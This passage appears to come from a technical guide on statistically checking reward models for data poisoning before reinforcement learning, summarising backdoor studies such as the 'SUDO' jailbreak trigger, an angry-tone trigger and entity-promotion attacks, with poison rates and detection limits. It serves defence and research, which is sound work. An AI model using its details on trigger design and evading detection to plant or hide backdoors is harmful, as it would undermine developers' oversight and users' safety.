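A value above 1.96 or below −1.96 would occur by chance about 5% of the time. With fewer than about 25 disagreements, the checker should calculate the probability directly from the binomial distribution, treating the b + c disagreements as tosses of a fair coin. The test also works on cases with three rejected responses, because each model still gets the whole case right or wrong.

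Suppose two models are each about 95% accurate on the 740 safety pairs and disagree on 30 of them. The margin of error for the difference in their accuracy is then ±1.5 points, compared with ±2.2 points if each model had scored a separate sample.

Shi and colleagues publish only totals, not results for individual pairs, but the totals are enough to test the smallest SAFER attack on the 3B model. The clean model got 702 safety pairs right and the poisoned one got 643, so b − c is 59. The clean model got only 38 pairs wrong, so c can't exceed 38 and b can't exceed 97. Those maximum values give the smallest possible z, which is 59/√135, or about 5.1. A difference that large would occur by chance less than one time in a million.

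Lambert and colleagues give maths and code equal weight in the reasoning category, although it has 447 maths pairs and 984 code pairs, so the checker should test the two parts separately. The code pairs are versions of the same 164 problems in six programming languages. They are therefore not independent, and the test will overstate the evidence unless the checker groups them by problem.

As with the tests on whole distributions, a significant result doesn't mean that the candidate is poisoned. *RewardBench 2* reports results for reward models trained from the same starting model on two preference datasets, neither of which was built as an attack. The best model trained on Skywork's data scored 22 points higher on focus and 11 points lower on factuality than the best one trained on Tülu's data. Running the same test between pairs of reference models shows how large such differences can be.

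### Comparing margins as well

Accuracy changes only when a margin crosses zero. If poison reduces a margin from 2.0 to 0.3, the reward model still ranks the pair correctly, but the policy gets much less extra reward for the better response during reinforcement learning. The average margin can therefore reveal a problem before accuracy does.

The checker standardises the margins as in the comparison of whole distributions, then subtracts:

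d = candidate's standardised margin − reference model's standardised margin

The standard error of the average of d over the n pairs in a category is the standard deviation of d divided by √n. In the illustrative case, d has a standard deviation of about 0.7 between two clean models, so the standard error for 740 safety pairs is about 0.026.

Suppose the standardised margins in this category are normally distributed with an average of 2.3 and a standard deviation of 1.4, which gives an accuracy of about 95%. If poison lowers every margin by 0.1, accuracy falls by about 0.8 points, or six pairs. McNemar's test would usually miss this drop, but the average margin falls by nearly four standard errors, a clear difference.

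The checker should compare this change with the changes in other categories. A candidate trained for longer than the reference model may have larger margins in every category, which could hide a decline in safety. If the average margin rises by 0.2 in chat and reasoning but stays the same in safety, the safety result is worth examining more closely.

This advantage is clearest when the poison slightly affects most pairs in a category. If it reverses only a few pairs, the average barely changes, so the checker should also read the pairs with the most negative values of d.

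### What happens when few pairs contain the target

In the illustrative case, 1% of the scored responses contain the target content. If the correct choice in 1% of the 740 safety pairs, or about seven pairs, depended on such content, reversing all seven would lower accuracy by 7/740. That is less than 1 point and well within the sampling error of ±1.6 points. As with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the share of affected pairs limits how far the accuracy can change.

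Pairing the results doesn't help much here. Suppose the two models would disagree on 30 other pairs anyway, 15 in each direction. After the poison reverses its seven pairs, the counts look like this:

| | Candidate right | Candidate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model right | 680 | 22 |
| Reference model wrong | 15 | 23 |

McNemar's test compares 22 with 15. A difference at least that large would occur by chance about a third of the time. With 30 ordinary disagreements, the poison would have to reverse about 13 pairs, or 1.8% of the category, for the result to be significant.

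The average margin doesn't reveal the attack either. If the poison raises the rejected response's score by 2 standard deviations in each of the seven pairs, the average margin falls by 0.019, which is less than one standard error.

These calculations are consistent with Best-of-Venom, where a poison that promoted a single entity left clean accuracy unchanged. A poison that needs a trigger might reverse none of the benchmark pairs.

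The drop in a category's accuracy depends on how many benchmark pairs the poison affects, which can be very different from the share of training data that was poisoned. SAFER's smallest attack flipped 0.5% of the training labels but lowered safety accuracy by 8 points, because the reward model applied what it had learned to many other safety prompts. An attack that promotes one company or politician affects far fewer benchmark pairs, so the checker still needs score differences to find it.

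### Dividing the categories further

Splitting categories into smaller slices can reveal a narrow effect. If the checker put the seven affected safety pairs in their own slice, the reference model would get all seven right and the candidate would get none right. But the checker rarely knows in advance which pairs belong together, and each split leaves fewer pairs in each slice.

For a slice of independent pairs, a rough formula gives the number needed to detect a fall 80% of the time at the usual 5% significance level:

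n ≈ 7.85 · (a + f) / f²

Here f is the fall in accuracy and a is the share of pairs on which two clean models would disagree. With a = 5%, detecting a fall of 2 points in a slice takes about 1,370 pairs, a fall of 5 points takes about 310, and a fall of 10 points takes about 120. The next table applies the formula to the parts of RewardBench's safety category.

| Part of the safety category | Pairs | Smallest fall the test would usually detect |
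|---|---|---|
| All safety pairs | 740 | 3 points |
| Pairs where the model should prefer a refusal | 490 | 4 points |
| Pairs where the model should prefer an answer | 250 | 6 points |
| Prompts from XSTest that deserve a refusal | 154 | 8 points |
| Questions from Do-Not-Answer | 136 | 9 points |
| Requests for dangerous content | 100 | 11 points |
| Requests for offensive content | 100 | 11 points |

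The most useful division is between pairs where the reward model should prefer a refusal and pairs where it should prefer an answer. An under-refusing model scores harmful answers above refusals, while an over-refusing model scores refusals above answers to harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. The two can have similar average safety scores. Among the models that Lambert and colleagues tested, Tülu 2 70B and StableLM 2 12B averaged 83.9% and 82.6% on safety, but scored 90.4% and 56.8% on the prompts that deserved an answer.

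Poison that makes a reward model favour answering every request could lower accuracy on harmful requests and raise it on harmless ones. Suppose a clean model gets 32 of the 250 harmless prompts wrong. If a poisoned model got all 250 right, that gain would offset a 6.5-point fall on the other 490 pairs, leaving the overall safety accuracy unchanged. Shi and colleagues give only the total for safety, so their results don't show which kind of error increased.

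The older benchmark is particularly useful for this division. According to *RewardBench 2*, each safety case in the newer benchmark has one response that doesn't comply with the request and three that do, so a reward model that favoured refusing everything could score well on this subset. A checker who uses only the newer benchmark should add harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

Comparing accuracy by type of harm takes more data than RewardBench has. Its sets of dangerous and offensive requests have 100 pairs each, enough to detect only a large drop. Detecting a 5-point drop in each of ten types of harm, such as fraud or self-harm, would take about 3,100 pairs.

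An attacker may also poison data in one language, especially if a small group of annotators supplies it. The number of pairs per language falls quickly in the public dataset from Frick and colleagues, which has 16,038 pairs in more than 121 languages, including 8,842 in English, 1,823 in Chinese, 1,779 in Russian, 568 in German and 338 in Korean.

The labels are votes from individual users, and even the best reward model agreed with 66.6% of them, so two clean models may disagree often. If they disagree on 20% of pairs, detecting a 5-point fall in accuracy takes about 785 pairs, which is more than the dataset has for German or Korean. Frick and colleagues also removed conversations that a moderation system flagged as harmful, so the dataset is unsuitable for comparing safety across languages.

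To tell whether a problem comes from one of the developer's own data sources, the checker needs relabelled held-out pairs from each source. Public benchmarks can't be used for this. About 310 pairs per source would usually be enough to detect a 5-point fall in accuracy if clean models disagree on 5% of pairs. Dividing the pairs by individual annotator is rarely practical. For example, the 16,038 votes in Frick and colleagues' dataset came from 6,120 people, an average of fewer than three each.

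The checker should choose a few ways to split the data before seeing any results, starting with refusal versus over-refusal and then the suspected sources. Testing many slices produces false alarms, so it requires the corrections explained in a later section. If a slice is too small to test alone, it is still worth reading its pairs with the most negative d, because a few similar pairs near the top of that list can suggest what to collect next.

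## Poisoning that these statistics miss

A poisoned reward model can pass all three checks even when they are done correctly. In the previous section, poison reversed seven of 740 safety pairs, and those reversals were indistinguishable from ordinary disagreements between the two models. Any one of the conditions in this table can hide an attack.

| Condition | Why the checks miss the poison | What the checker can do |
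|---|---|---|
| The scored set lacks the trigger or the target content | The candidate scores the set as a clean model would | Add likely targets, the prompts planned for reinforcement learning, and reworded prompts |
| The reference model has the same poison | The poison cancels out in the comparison | Add a reference model with separate data and a different base |
| Too few scored responses contain the affected content | The effect is smaller than the sampling error | Collect more examples, if there is a suspicion to follow |
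| The effect is no larger than ordinary variation | The candidate looks like one more clean model | Use closer reference models and more specific tests, which help only up to a point |

Scoring more randomly chosen prompts is a slow way to find missing content. If a share q of all prompts contains the trigger, a random sample of N prompts contains none of them with this probability:

(1 − q)^N

A trigger that occurs in one prompt in 10,000 is absent from about 61% of samples of 5,000 prompts. If one such prompt is sampled, its few responses will look like other outliers. The checker therefore has to add suspicious content to the sample deliberately.

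Ordinary variation is harder to overcome. Suppose that two clean models' scores for each response in a slice differ randomly, with standard deviation s. Suppose also that the models differ on the slice as a whole, by an amount with standard deviation t. The average score difference over n responses then has this standard deviation:

√(t² + s²/n)

With s = 0.5 and t = 0.1, √(t² + s²/n) is 0.15 for n = 20 responses, 0.106 for 200 and 0.100 for 20,000. More responses reduce only the second term, s²/n, so a poison that shifts the whole slice by 0.1 will look like an ordinary difference however many responses the checker scores. A reference model with a more similar training recipe can reduce t, but probably not to zero.

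Some attacks have a small effect on accuracy. RankPoison lowered its reward model's safety accuracy by about 1 point, whereas the smallest SAFER attack on the 3B model lowered safety accuracy by 8 points.

### A trigger that ordinary test pairs don't contain

The best-known example of a hidden trigger comes from *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, in which Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated a malicious annotator who supplies prompts as well as labels. They poisoned the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF by adding the word "SUDO" to the end of some prompts and labeling the harmful response as the chosen one. They trained reward models based on LLaMA-2 7B and 13B, then tested each on about 2,200 ordinary pairs and on the same pairs with the trigger added.

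| Share of training pairs poisoned | 7B, ordinary pairs | 7B, with trigger | 13B, ordinary pairs | 13B, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% (212 pairs) | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% (4,253 pairs) | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

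Adding 212 poisoned examples was enough to push accuracy below 50% when the trigger was present. On ordinary pairs, even the models with 10% poisoned data were about as accurate as the clean ones. The margin of error for 74% accuracy on 2,200 pairs is ±1.8 points, and no poisoned model scored more than 1.8 points below its clean counterpart, so a category check on ordinary pairs would not have detected the poisoning.

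Rando and Tramèr also tried poisoning only the most harmful conversations, or only those about murder, and got broadly similar results. Six other triggers worked about as well as "SUDO". One was a single token. Another was a row of question marks, which ordinary users also type, so a trigger doesn't have to look strange.

A plot of the margins shows how strongly the reward model prefers the wrong response, which accuracy doesn't measure. Each point is one test pair, with its margin without the trigger on the horizontal axis and its margin with the trigger on the vertical axis.

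In a clean model, the trigger makes little difference, so the margins with and without it have a strong positive correlation. As the share of poisoned data increases, the correlation becomes negative and keeps falling. Pairs with the largest positive margins without the trigger tend to have the most negative margins with it, which indicates that the trigger reverses the model's preferences. If the trigger only made the rankings random, the correlation would be close to zero and accuracy would be about 50%.

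A trigger that completely reverses how the reward model ranks responses might not change the histogram of scores at all. If two responses score 1.4 and 0.2 without the trigger, and 0.2 and 1.4 with it, the set of scores is the same. Comparing whole distributions would therefore miss the attack even if every prompt in the scored set contained the trigger. The score differences and the margins would both reveal it.

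The plot makes the attack obvious, but only someone who already knows the trigger can draw it. Someone who doesn't know it has to guess it or find a set of prompts that contains it.

### Finding prompts that contain the trigger

Poison in the reward model harms users only if it also affects the policy. Rando and Tramèr trained policies with PPO against their 7B reward models. They collected responses to 224 test prompts, with and without the trigger, and used a clean reward model to measure how harmful the responses were.

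The harmful behaviour appeared when about 5% of the data was poisoned, ten times the share that was enough to corrupt the reward model. More poison may help because it makes the reward model more confident in its wrong preferences and gives the policy more prompts on which harmful behaviour gets a high score. Poisoning 3% of the data was enough if the policy trained for two passes over the data instead of one. It was also enough if all the poisoned prompts were about murder, but then the behaviour hardly spread to other topics.

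The amount of poisoned data an attack needs probably depends on the training setup, so a developer shouldn't treat 5% as a safety threshold. Rando and Tramèr used an existing dataset of responses that didn't come from the models they were attacking, and they warn that the attack might work differently with the models' own responses. They also poisoned the supervised fine-tuning data. They say the attack works without this, but Sanderson and colleagues, using different models and a different trigger, found that poisoning the reward model alone failed even at 5%.

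The attack also relied on the developer reusing the preference prompts for reinforcement learning. If the policy has to encounter the trigger during training, the trigger must be in the prompts planned for that training, so the checker can include those prompts in the scored set.

For example, suppose the checker takes 2,200 held-out pairs from the suspect source, keeps the prompts unchanged and gets new labels from someone else. If 5% of the prompts contain the trigger, that is 110 pairs. Based on the accuracy figures in the table, a clean 7B model would get about 81 of them right and the poisoned one about 31. If the two models also disagree on 10% of the other pairs, McNemar's test gives a z of about 3, which is clear evidence of a difference. With 0.5% poison, only 11 pairs would contain the trigger, and the poisoned model would get only three or four more wrong than the clean one, which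 is too few for the test to detect.

This approach needs pairs in which one response is clearly worse. If the checker only has samples from a well-behaved policy, every response to a triggered prompt may be a polite refusal, and the reversed preference would have little effect on the scores.

If the training data is available, the checker can also search its prompts for unusual words or phrases that recur. A fixed trigger used in 212 poisoned pairs appears at least 212 times. The checker can add each suspicious phrase to the prompts of some reliable pairs and see whether the margins reverse.

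A checker without the training data could try every token in the vocabulary as a trigger. A model based on Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens, so testing each one on 20 pairs takes about 5.1 million scores. That is 256 times as many as the illustrative scored set needs, but it may be feasible for a small reward model. There are about 16 billion two-token triggers, too many to test this way.

Finally, the developer can use new prompts from a trusted source for reinforcement learning. The reward model would still be poisoned, but an arbitrary trigger would rarely appear during training. The policy should therefore be less likely to learn the harmful behaviour, although the experiments didn't test this.

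### Newer tests of a public poisoned model

Rando and Tramèr released some of their poisoned reward models, so other researchers can test methods against a known attack. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* used one of them, a 7B model trained with 10% poisoned data. Without the trigger, this model ranked 73.9% of 2,312 harmlessness pairs correctly. Adding the trigger, "SUDO", to the prompt reversed the rankings of 1,580 (92.5%) of those correctly ranked pairs.

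That percentage excludes pairs that the model originally ranked wrongly, so it doesn't measure the fall in overall accuracy. The pairs that stayed correct are only 5.5% of the test set. But in the original experiments, a 7B model with the same share of poison ranked 27.2% of all triggered pairs correctly. If the two test sets are comparable, most of those must be pairs that the model originally ranked wrongly and the trigger corrected. So the trigger seems to reverse almost the whole ranking, including its mistakes.

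The trigger also affected rankings well outside harmlessness. On pairs of true and false answers based on TruthfulQA, it reversed 96.9% of the pairs that the model ranked correctly without it. For example, the model preferred "California" to "Georgia" as the state that produces the most peaches, but switched to "Georgia" when the prompt contained the trigger. Someone testing a list of possible triggers may therefore be able to use simple factual pairs, which are easier to label than safety pairs.

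A high reversal rate isn't always a sign of poisoning. The study also attached a warning to the better response in each pair and an endorsement to the worse one, trying up to five combinations of phrases. This reversed 36.0% of correctly ranked harmlessness pairs for an 8B Skywork reward model and 76.0% for Beaver-7B, a reward model trained for safety. Neither was one of the deliberately poisoned models. A reversal caused by a word in the prompt is more suspicious, because both responses share the prompt and the word has no bearing on which is better.

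The study's detector, which uses the reward model's internal activations, may miss a trigger if it was trained on a different one. Its accuracy on attached phrases fell from 93.9% to 83.1% when the phrases were of a kind it hadn't trained on, and its accuracy on paraphrased responses fell from 94.6% to 72.5% when a different language model wrote the paraphrases. Those tests used the Skywork model and no triggers, so they are only indirect evidence of how the detector would handle a new trigger.

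### Triggers in ordinary language

A trigger can also be the tone of a prompt. *GREAT* (Dutta, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that makes a policy comply with violent requests when the user sounds angry. The angry text varies in topic and wording, so no single phrase identifies it. Most of the experiments used direct preference optimisation, but some used PPO with a separate reward model.

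In the PPO experiments with 10% poison, the policies gave harmful responses to 69.2% (Gemma-2B) and 75.4% (Llama-3.2-3B) of violent requests that came with new angry sentences. Policies poisoned with the fixed trigger "SUDO" did so for 46.3% and 49.4% of the same kind of request. On normal prompts, the harmful rate was 22% to 25% for both attacks. The comparison doesn't include an unpoisoned policy, so it doesn't show how much of the harm came from the poison. The figures also measure the policies' responses, not the reward models' scores.

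Searching the training data is less useful against this attack. Each trigger sentence appeared only two to four times in the poisoned data, so a search for recurring phrases would probably miss them. Adding the angry text raised perplexity by 2.7%, compared with 59% for the fixed string. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. Dutta and colleagues also asked GPT-5.2 to look for poisoned examples. It found more of them, with fewer false alarms, when they gave it more information about the trigger, which a checker normally won't have.

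A natural trigger is much more likely than an arbitrary string to appear in a scored set by chance, since chatbot users are sometimes angry. But this attack needs anger and a violent request in the same prompt. If 5% of prompts are violent requests and 2% of those are angry, only five of the 5,000 prompts in the illustrative scored set would have both. That is too few to test, and the checker would have no reason to examine them as a group.

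A natural trigger helps the checker mainly because a close imitation may be enough to activate it. In the experiments with direct preference optimisation, a Llama-3.1-8B policy with 10% poison gave harmful responses to 86.1% of violent requests with angry sentences from its training data, and to 85.6% with new ones. The rate was about the same for new topics. A checker who wrote some angry sentences would probably activate a backdoor like this without knowing the attacker's wording, whereas a guess at a fixed string has to be much closer.

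The checker could therefore rewrite prompts in different tones, such as angry, frightened, flattering or urgent. Testing ten tones on ten topics, with 50 pairs for each combination, would take 10,000 scores, half as many as the illustrative scored set. The checker could also vary dialect, profession and language. These tests will still miss any property that nobody thinks of, and finding an attack that combines several properties would take many more tests.

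Clean reward models also react to changes in the prompt, and not always sensibly. *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* tested this with similar prompts that need different answers, for example about the primary colours in additive and subtractive colour models. Reward models based on LLaMA-7B scored the right answer above the other prompt's answer only 53.6% of the time, while people preferred the right answer about 83% of the time. When the answer was fixed, the reward models scored it higher under the matching prompt 49.4% of the time. The second result is less surprising because preference training doesn't determine the constant added to each prompt's scores.

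Those reward models date from 2023, and newer ones may do better. But the checker still needs a reference model to show how much a change of tone normally matters. It is best to compare margins, since prompt constants cancel:

excess change = (candidate's margin with the added text − its margin without it) − (the same difference for the reference model)

In the illustrative case, the difference in margin between two clean models has a standard deviation of about 0.7. If the variation with and without the added text were independent, the excess change would have a standard deviation of about 1 per pair. Averaging over fifty pairs would reduce the standard error to about 0.14. A trigger that turned an average margin of 1 into −1 would give an excess change of −2, about 14 standard errors from zero. Even a change of −0.5 would be about 3.5 standard errors from zero.

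### Why the starting policy matters

The scored set can also lack the responses that matter. During reinforcement learning, the policy writes text that nobody scored beforehand and learns from the scores the reward model gives it. Lamparth and colleagues prove a result about this problem for the case of removing a known bias from a reward model, such as a preference for long responses.

Removing a bias can have several outcomes. It succeeds if the policy improves and no other unwanted bias changes. In bias substitution, the policy shifts towards another bias without improving overall. In overcorrection, the policy gets worse but no other bias changes. The policy may also improve while another bias changes.

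Substitution occurred when Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was trained against an 8B Skywork reward model with a penalty for length. The strongest penalty reduced the average response from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the policy's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, so a developer who measured only length and MMLU would have considered the penalty a success.

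The proof applies to any score calculated on a fixed distribution of evaluation responses, including accuracy, win rates, correlations and distances between reward models:

1. Keep the reward model before and after the correction, the true quality of every response, the list of biases, the KL penalty β and the evaluation distribution the same.
2. Change only the starting policy. In a simplified mathematical setting, Lamparth and colleagues construct four starting policies that lead to the four different outcomes.
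3. The evaluation data is identical in all four cases, so any score calculated from it is identical too.

Therefore, no such score can predict whether the correction will succeed, cause substitution or go too far, even if the score is calculated using the true quality of each evaluation response.

The formula for the best possible policy shows why the starting policy matters so much. In the earlier example, poison raised the share of target content from 1% to about 7%. If the starting policy instead produces such content in one response in a million, training with the same reward model raises that to only about seven in a million. The scored set and the reward model's scores are the same in both cases.

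Lamparth and colleagues also prove that adding responses from the trained policies is enough to tell the outcomes apart. The definitions of the outcomes depend only on how the policy's average quality and average biases change, so anyone who can measure these averages can identify the outcome. The result requires a measure of true quality. It also covers only the biases on the list, so a shift towards an unlisted bias could still go unnoticed.

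Neither theorem is about poisoning, so applying them to it is an inference. Their relevant point is that a fixed scored set can't determine what a particular policy will learn. More simply, a clean and a poisoned reward model could give identical scores to everything in the scored set and differ only on other text, in which case all the statistics would be identical too.

The first theorem proves that some starting policies lead to different outcomes, but it doesn't establish how common this is. Comparing the reward model with a clean reference model on a fixed scored set can still reveal the poison if the set contains the target content.

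The second theorem supports testing the reward model on responses selected for high scores before the main training run. Lamparth and colleagues recommend best-of-N selection or a short reinforcement learning run, with at least two starting policies. Best-of-N selection is convenient because it doesn't require training a policy. The checker can sample 64 responses for each prompt, pick the candidate's highest-scoring response and the reference model's, and compare the two sets of responses.

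Among the successful attacks in Best-of-Venom, the lowest starting rate of target content was 0.8% of the policy's responses. At that rate, if scores are normally distributed and the poison raises the scores of responses with target content by 2 standard deviations, about 18% of the candidate's top responses would contain target content, compared with about 0.8% of the reference model's. With 1,000 prompts, the counts would be roughly 175 and eight, and the checker could notice the pattern without having guessed the target.

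Best-of-N selection doesn't help if the prompts lack the trigger, or if the policy almost never writes the target content. If it writes that content once per million samples on average, the 64,000 samples in this example have about a 6% chance of including it. A short reinforcement learning run can bring out rarer behaviour because the policy changes as it trains, but the developer should keep that policy isolated and discard it after the test.

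## Judging a flagged difference and deciding whether to start reinforcement learning

When a check flags a difference between the candidate and the reference model, the cause may be poison, chance, or a harmless change in how the developer trained the candidate. Training a few more reward models can usually narrow down the cause, and should take less compute than a full reinforcement learning run.

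### Measuring ordinary variation

The most direct way to find out how much clean reward models differ is to train several of them. The developer keeps the vetted data, base model and settings the same, and changes only the random seed and the order of the training pairs. The checker then does the following:

1. Set one clean model aside as the reference model.
2. Compare each of the other clean models with it, using one scored set and one statistic, such as the average score difference on a slice.
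3. Compare the candidate with the reference model in the same way.
4. Count how many of the clean results are at least as far from zero as the candidate's.

If the candidate is just another clean model, its result is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. When b of the k clean results are at least as extreme as the candidate's, the p-value is

p = (1 + b) / (1 + k)

With 19 clean runs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/20, or 0.05, no matter how much larger the candidate's result is than the others. Reaching 0.01 would take 99 clean runs, which few developers will pay for.

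The checker can draw stronger conclusions from a few runs by assuming that the clean results follow a normal distribution. The last column of the table shows how far the candidate's result must be from the clean average to be significant at the 5% level under this assumption.

| Clean runs | Smallest rank-based p-value | Distance needed, in clean standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 15.6 |
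| 4 | 0.20 | 3.6 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 2.4 |
| 19 | 0.05 | 2.2 |

Going from two runs to four helps far more than going from 9 to 19. Four or five clean runs are probably a reasonable minimum.

Both methods test whether the candidate could have been trained with the same recipe as the clean models. If the developer trained the candidate on extra data, a small p-value may only reflect the extra data.

### How much clean models disagree

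The most useful published figures come from Eisenstein and colleagues. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. The standard deviation of held-out accuracy among the 25 was only 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 responses, they gave their highest scores to different responses more than half the time, on both summaries and helpful dialogue.

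How much accuracy varies is a poor guide to how much scores vary, so a checker has to measure the variation of each statistic separately. Reward models agreed more when they shared a pretraining seed, which is the relevant case when the candidate and the clean models have the same base. Agreement fell as reinforcement learning changed the policy's responses, especially with a weak KL penalty, so variation measured on the starting policy's samples may be too low for later samples.

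Clean models disagree much more about some responses than others. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) describes ten reward models trained on the same preference data in different orders. The standard deviation of their margins had a long tail, meaning the models disagreed strongly about a minority of pairs. A score difference of 1 could therefore be unusual for one response but ordinary for another. With enough clean runs, the checker can divide each score difference by the clean models' standard deviation for that response.

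Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, report large disagreements among ten reward models based on Gemma 2B. In all four RewardBench categories, the median variance of the ten scores for a chosen response was above 3.8, a standard deviation of about 2. The margins also varied considerably, so the models didn't differ only by a constant. However, the ten models shared one frozen network and differed only in the final layer that produces the score, so they are not ten full retrainings. The figures are also in raw score units, and standardising the scores would remove any disagreement due to different scales.

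For category accuracy, the variation between runs can be larger than the sampling error discussed earlier. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes retraining language models and changing only the seed, which set the data order and some of the starting weights. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, the sampling error was ±3.4 points and the variation between runs was about twice that. The accuracy of the reward models trained by Eisenstein and colleagues varied much less between runs, but they were tested on data like their training data. A developer can't assume that either result applies to a new training recipe.

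### Testing many slices

A checker who tests 200 slices at the 5% level should expect about 10 false alarms from a clean candidate. If the tests were independent, the chance of getting at least one would be above 99.99%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 200 slices, a p-value must be below 0.05/200, or 0.00025, to count as significant, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. Christian and colleagues used this correction when they compared how reward models with different base models ranked words about moral values. Their threshold was 0.00125, and one comparison, on words about fairness, didn't meet it.

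The correction makes weak effects much harder to detect. With 19 clean runs and normally distributed variation, a slice has to be about 4.7 clean standard deviations from the average to be flagged, instead of 2.2. Rank-based p-values can't meet the corrected threshold without at least 3,999 clean runs.

One solution is to rank the models by their largest deviation on any slice. For each of the 200 slices, the checker calculates how far each model is from the average of the other 19, in units of their standard deviation, and then takes each model's largest value. If the candidate's largest value exceeds those of all 19 clean models, the p-value for the whole search is 0.05.

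The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged slices to a chosen level q:

1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest position i at which the p-value is no greater than i · q/m.
3. Flag the slices in positions 1 to i.

Suppose m is 200, q is 0.05, and the four smallest p-values are 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0012 and 0.004. The limits for the first four positions are 0.00025, 0.0005, 0.00075 and 0.001. If no later p-value is within its limit, the procedure flags two slices, whereas Bonferroni would flag only the first. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for many kinds of positively related ones. Tests on overlapping slices may not meet this condition, so the procedure is better for choosing what to investigate than for deciding to stop a training run.

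The checker should then test the flagged slices on a second scored set that nobody has looked at. This set needs different prompts because responses to the same prompt are related. With five flagged slices, the Bonferroni threshold is now 0.05/5, or 0.01, which is much easier to meet.

Scoring a second set of responses can only rule out chance in which responses the checker sampled. If the candidate's random seed gave it a slight preference for cheerful answers, that preference will appear in every scored set. To find out whether the seed is responsible, the developer has to retrain the candidate on the same data with a new seed.

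### How many flagged models are poisoned

Even a good check can be wrong about most of the models it flags, because most reward models are probably clean. Suppose that 1% of reward models are poisoned, and that the check catches 60% of those but also flags 5% of clean models. Out of 10,000 models:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Clean | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
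| Total | 555 | 9,445 | 10,000 |

Only 60 of the 555 flagged models, about 11%, are poisoned. Passing the check reduces the probability of poison from 1% to about 0.4%.

The general formula, where π is the share of models that are poisoned, is

share of flagged models that are poisoned = (detection rate × π) / (detection rate × π + false alarm rate × (1 − π))

*Behavioral Canaries* (Chen, Yuan and Kairouz, 2026) gives the same formula for an audit that tests whether an AI provider trained on private documents. The audit detected 67% of violations with a false alarm rate of 10%. Half of the policies in the experiment were violations, so about 87% of flags were correct. If only 1% had been violations, about 6% of flags would have been correct.

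Nobody knows what share of reward models are poisoned, so 1% is only an assumption. A developer with specific grounds for suspicion, such as a compromised annotator account, might assume 10% instead. About 57% of the models that the same check flags would then be poisoned.

It also helps to retrain every flagged model on its original data with a new seed and repeat the check. If the second check is independent of the first and has the same detection and false alarm rates, about 59% of the models flagged twice will be poisoned. The real figure could be lower because some harmless causes, such as unusual training data, would produce a flag both times.

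### Innocent explanations and how to test them

A difference that survives retraining probably comes from the data, the base model or the training settings. That still doesn't make it an attack.

| Explanation | What it would look like | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| New data | Scores change on the topics that the new data covers | Get a sample relabelled, then retrain with the new labels |
| Changed labelling guidelines | Labels change on one date for all annotators | Get the same pairs labelled under both versions |
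| Different base model | Broad changes in taste or values | Retrain the reference model from the candidate's base |
| Length or style bias | Scores follow the feature on any topic | Compare responses that match on the feature |
| Content that comes with better writing | The content scores highly only in good responses | Compare versions of equal quality, with and without the content |

Suppose a developer adds 5,000 pairs about medicine and the candidate's scores for medical answers change. Retraining without those pairs would probably undo the change whether they were poisoned or merely informative, so relabelling is more useful. Trusted annotators label a sample of the new pairs without seeing the original labels. If they disagree with the original labels on 25% of ordinary pairs but on 70% of those that mention a certain drug, the labels on that drug need an explanation. This test won't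 reveal attacks in which the labels are correct, such as Duan and colleagues' attack with altered images.

A change in annotation guidelines can explain a flagged difference. If new instructions tell annotators to prefer shorter refusals, every annotator's choices should shift soon after the change. A shift that appears in only one vendor's work, or that began before the change, needs another explanation. The checker should also find out who approved the new guidelines, since an insider could use them to poison the data.

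**Different base model.** The difference between Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models mentioned earlier was large enough to change which answers scored highest. In the 2026 study by Christian and colleagues, the ten highest-scoring single-word answers of the Gemma-based models included an average of five words about relationships, such as "love", and none about personal achievement or freedom. The Llama-based models averaged 3.7 words about relationships and 2.3 about personal achievement or freedom.

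The same pattern appeared in the language models before any preference training. This suggests a test that takes little compute, for a checker who can't retrain the reference model. The log of the ratio between two language models' probabilities for an answer is a kind of score difference. In all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 and a Gemma 2 model, this log ratio was higher for "freedom" than for "love". If the base models differ in the same direction as the reward models, the candidate probably inherited the difference, though someone could still have poisoned the base model itself.

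Reward models often learn length and style biases from ordinary data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that features such as jargon and vagueness tended to correlate with human preferences in training data, and that reward models can learn them as shortcuts. Further training on pairs in which the rejected response had the unwanted feature reduced all five biases the study tested.

To test whether style explains a flagged difference, the checker can pair responses of similar length and style and see whether the suspected content still raises the score difference. *RewardExplainer* keeps a suspected bias only if it meets two conditions, both worth copying. The reward model must disagree with a clear human preference, and the score must rise when the suspected feature is added and fall when it is removed.

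A length bias can be deliberate, as it was in the RankPoison attack. The checker should compare how often the chosen response is longer in each data source. If the rates are similar, the bias is probably ordinary. If one vendor accounts for most of the bias, the checker should examine that vendor's labels.

### When the suspicious content is also better written

Content can score highly because it tends to appear in good responses, and this can be misleading. *Alignment Tampering* shows this with a policy trained to respond in two ways when a prompt contained the words "can you". About half of its responses were helpful and safe but kept mentioning "AI". The others were unhelpful or harmful and didn't mention it.

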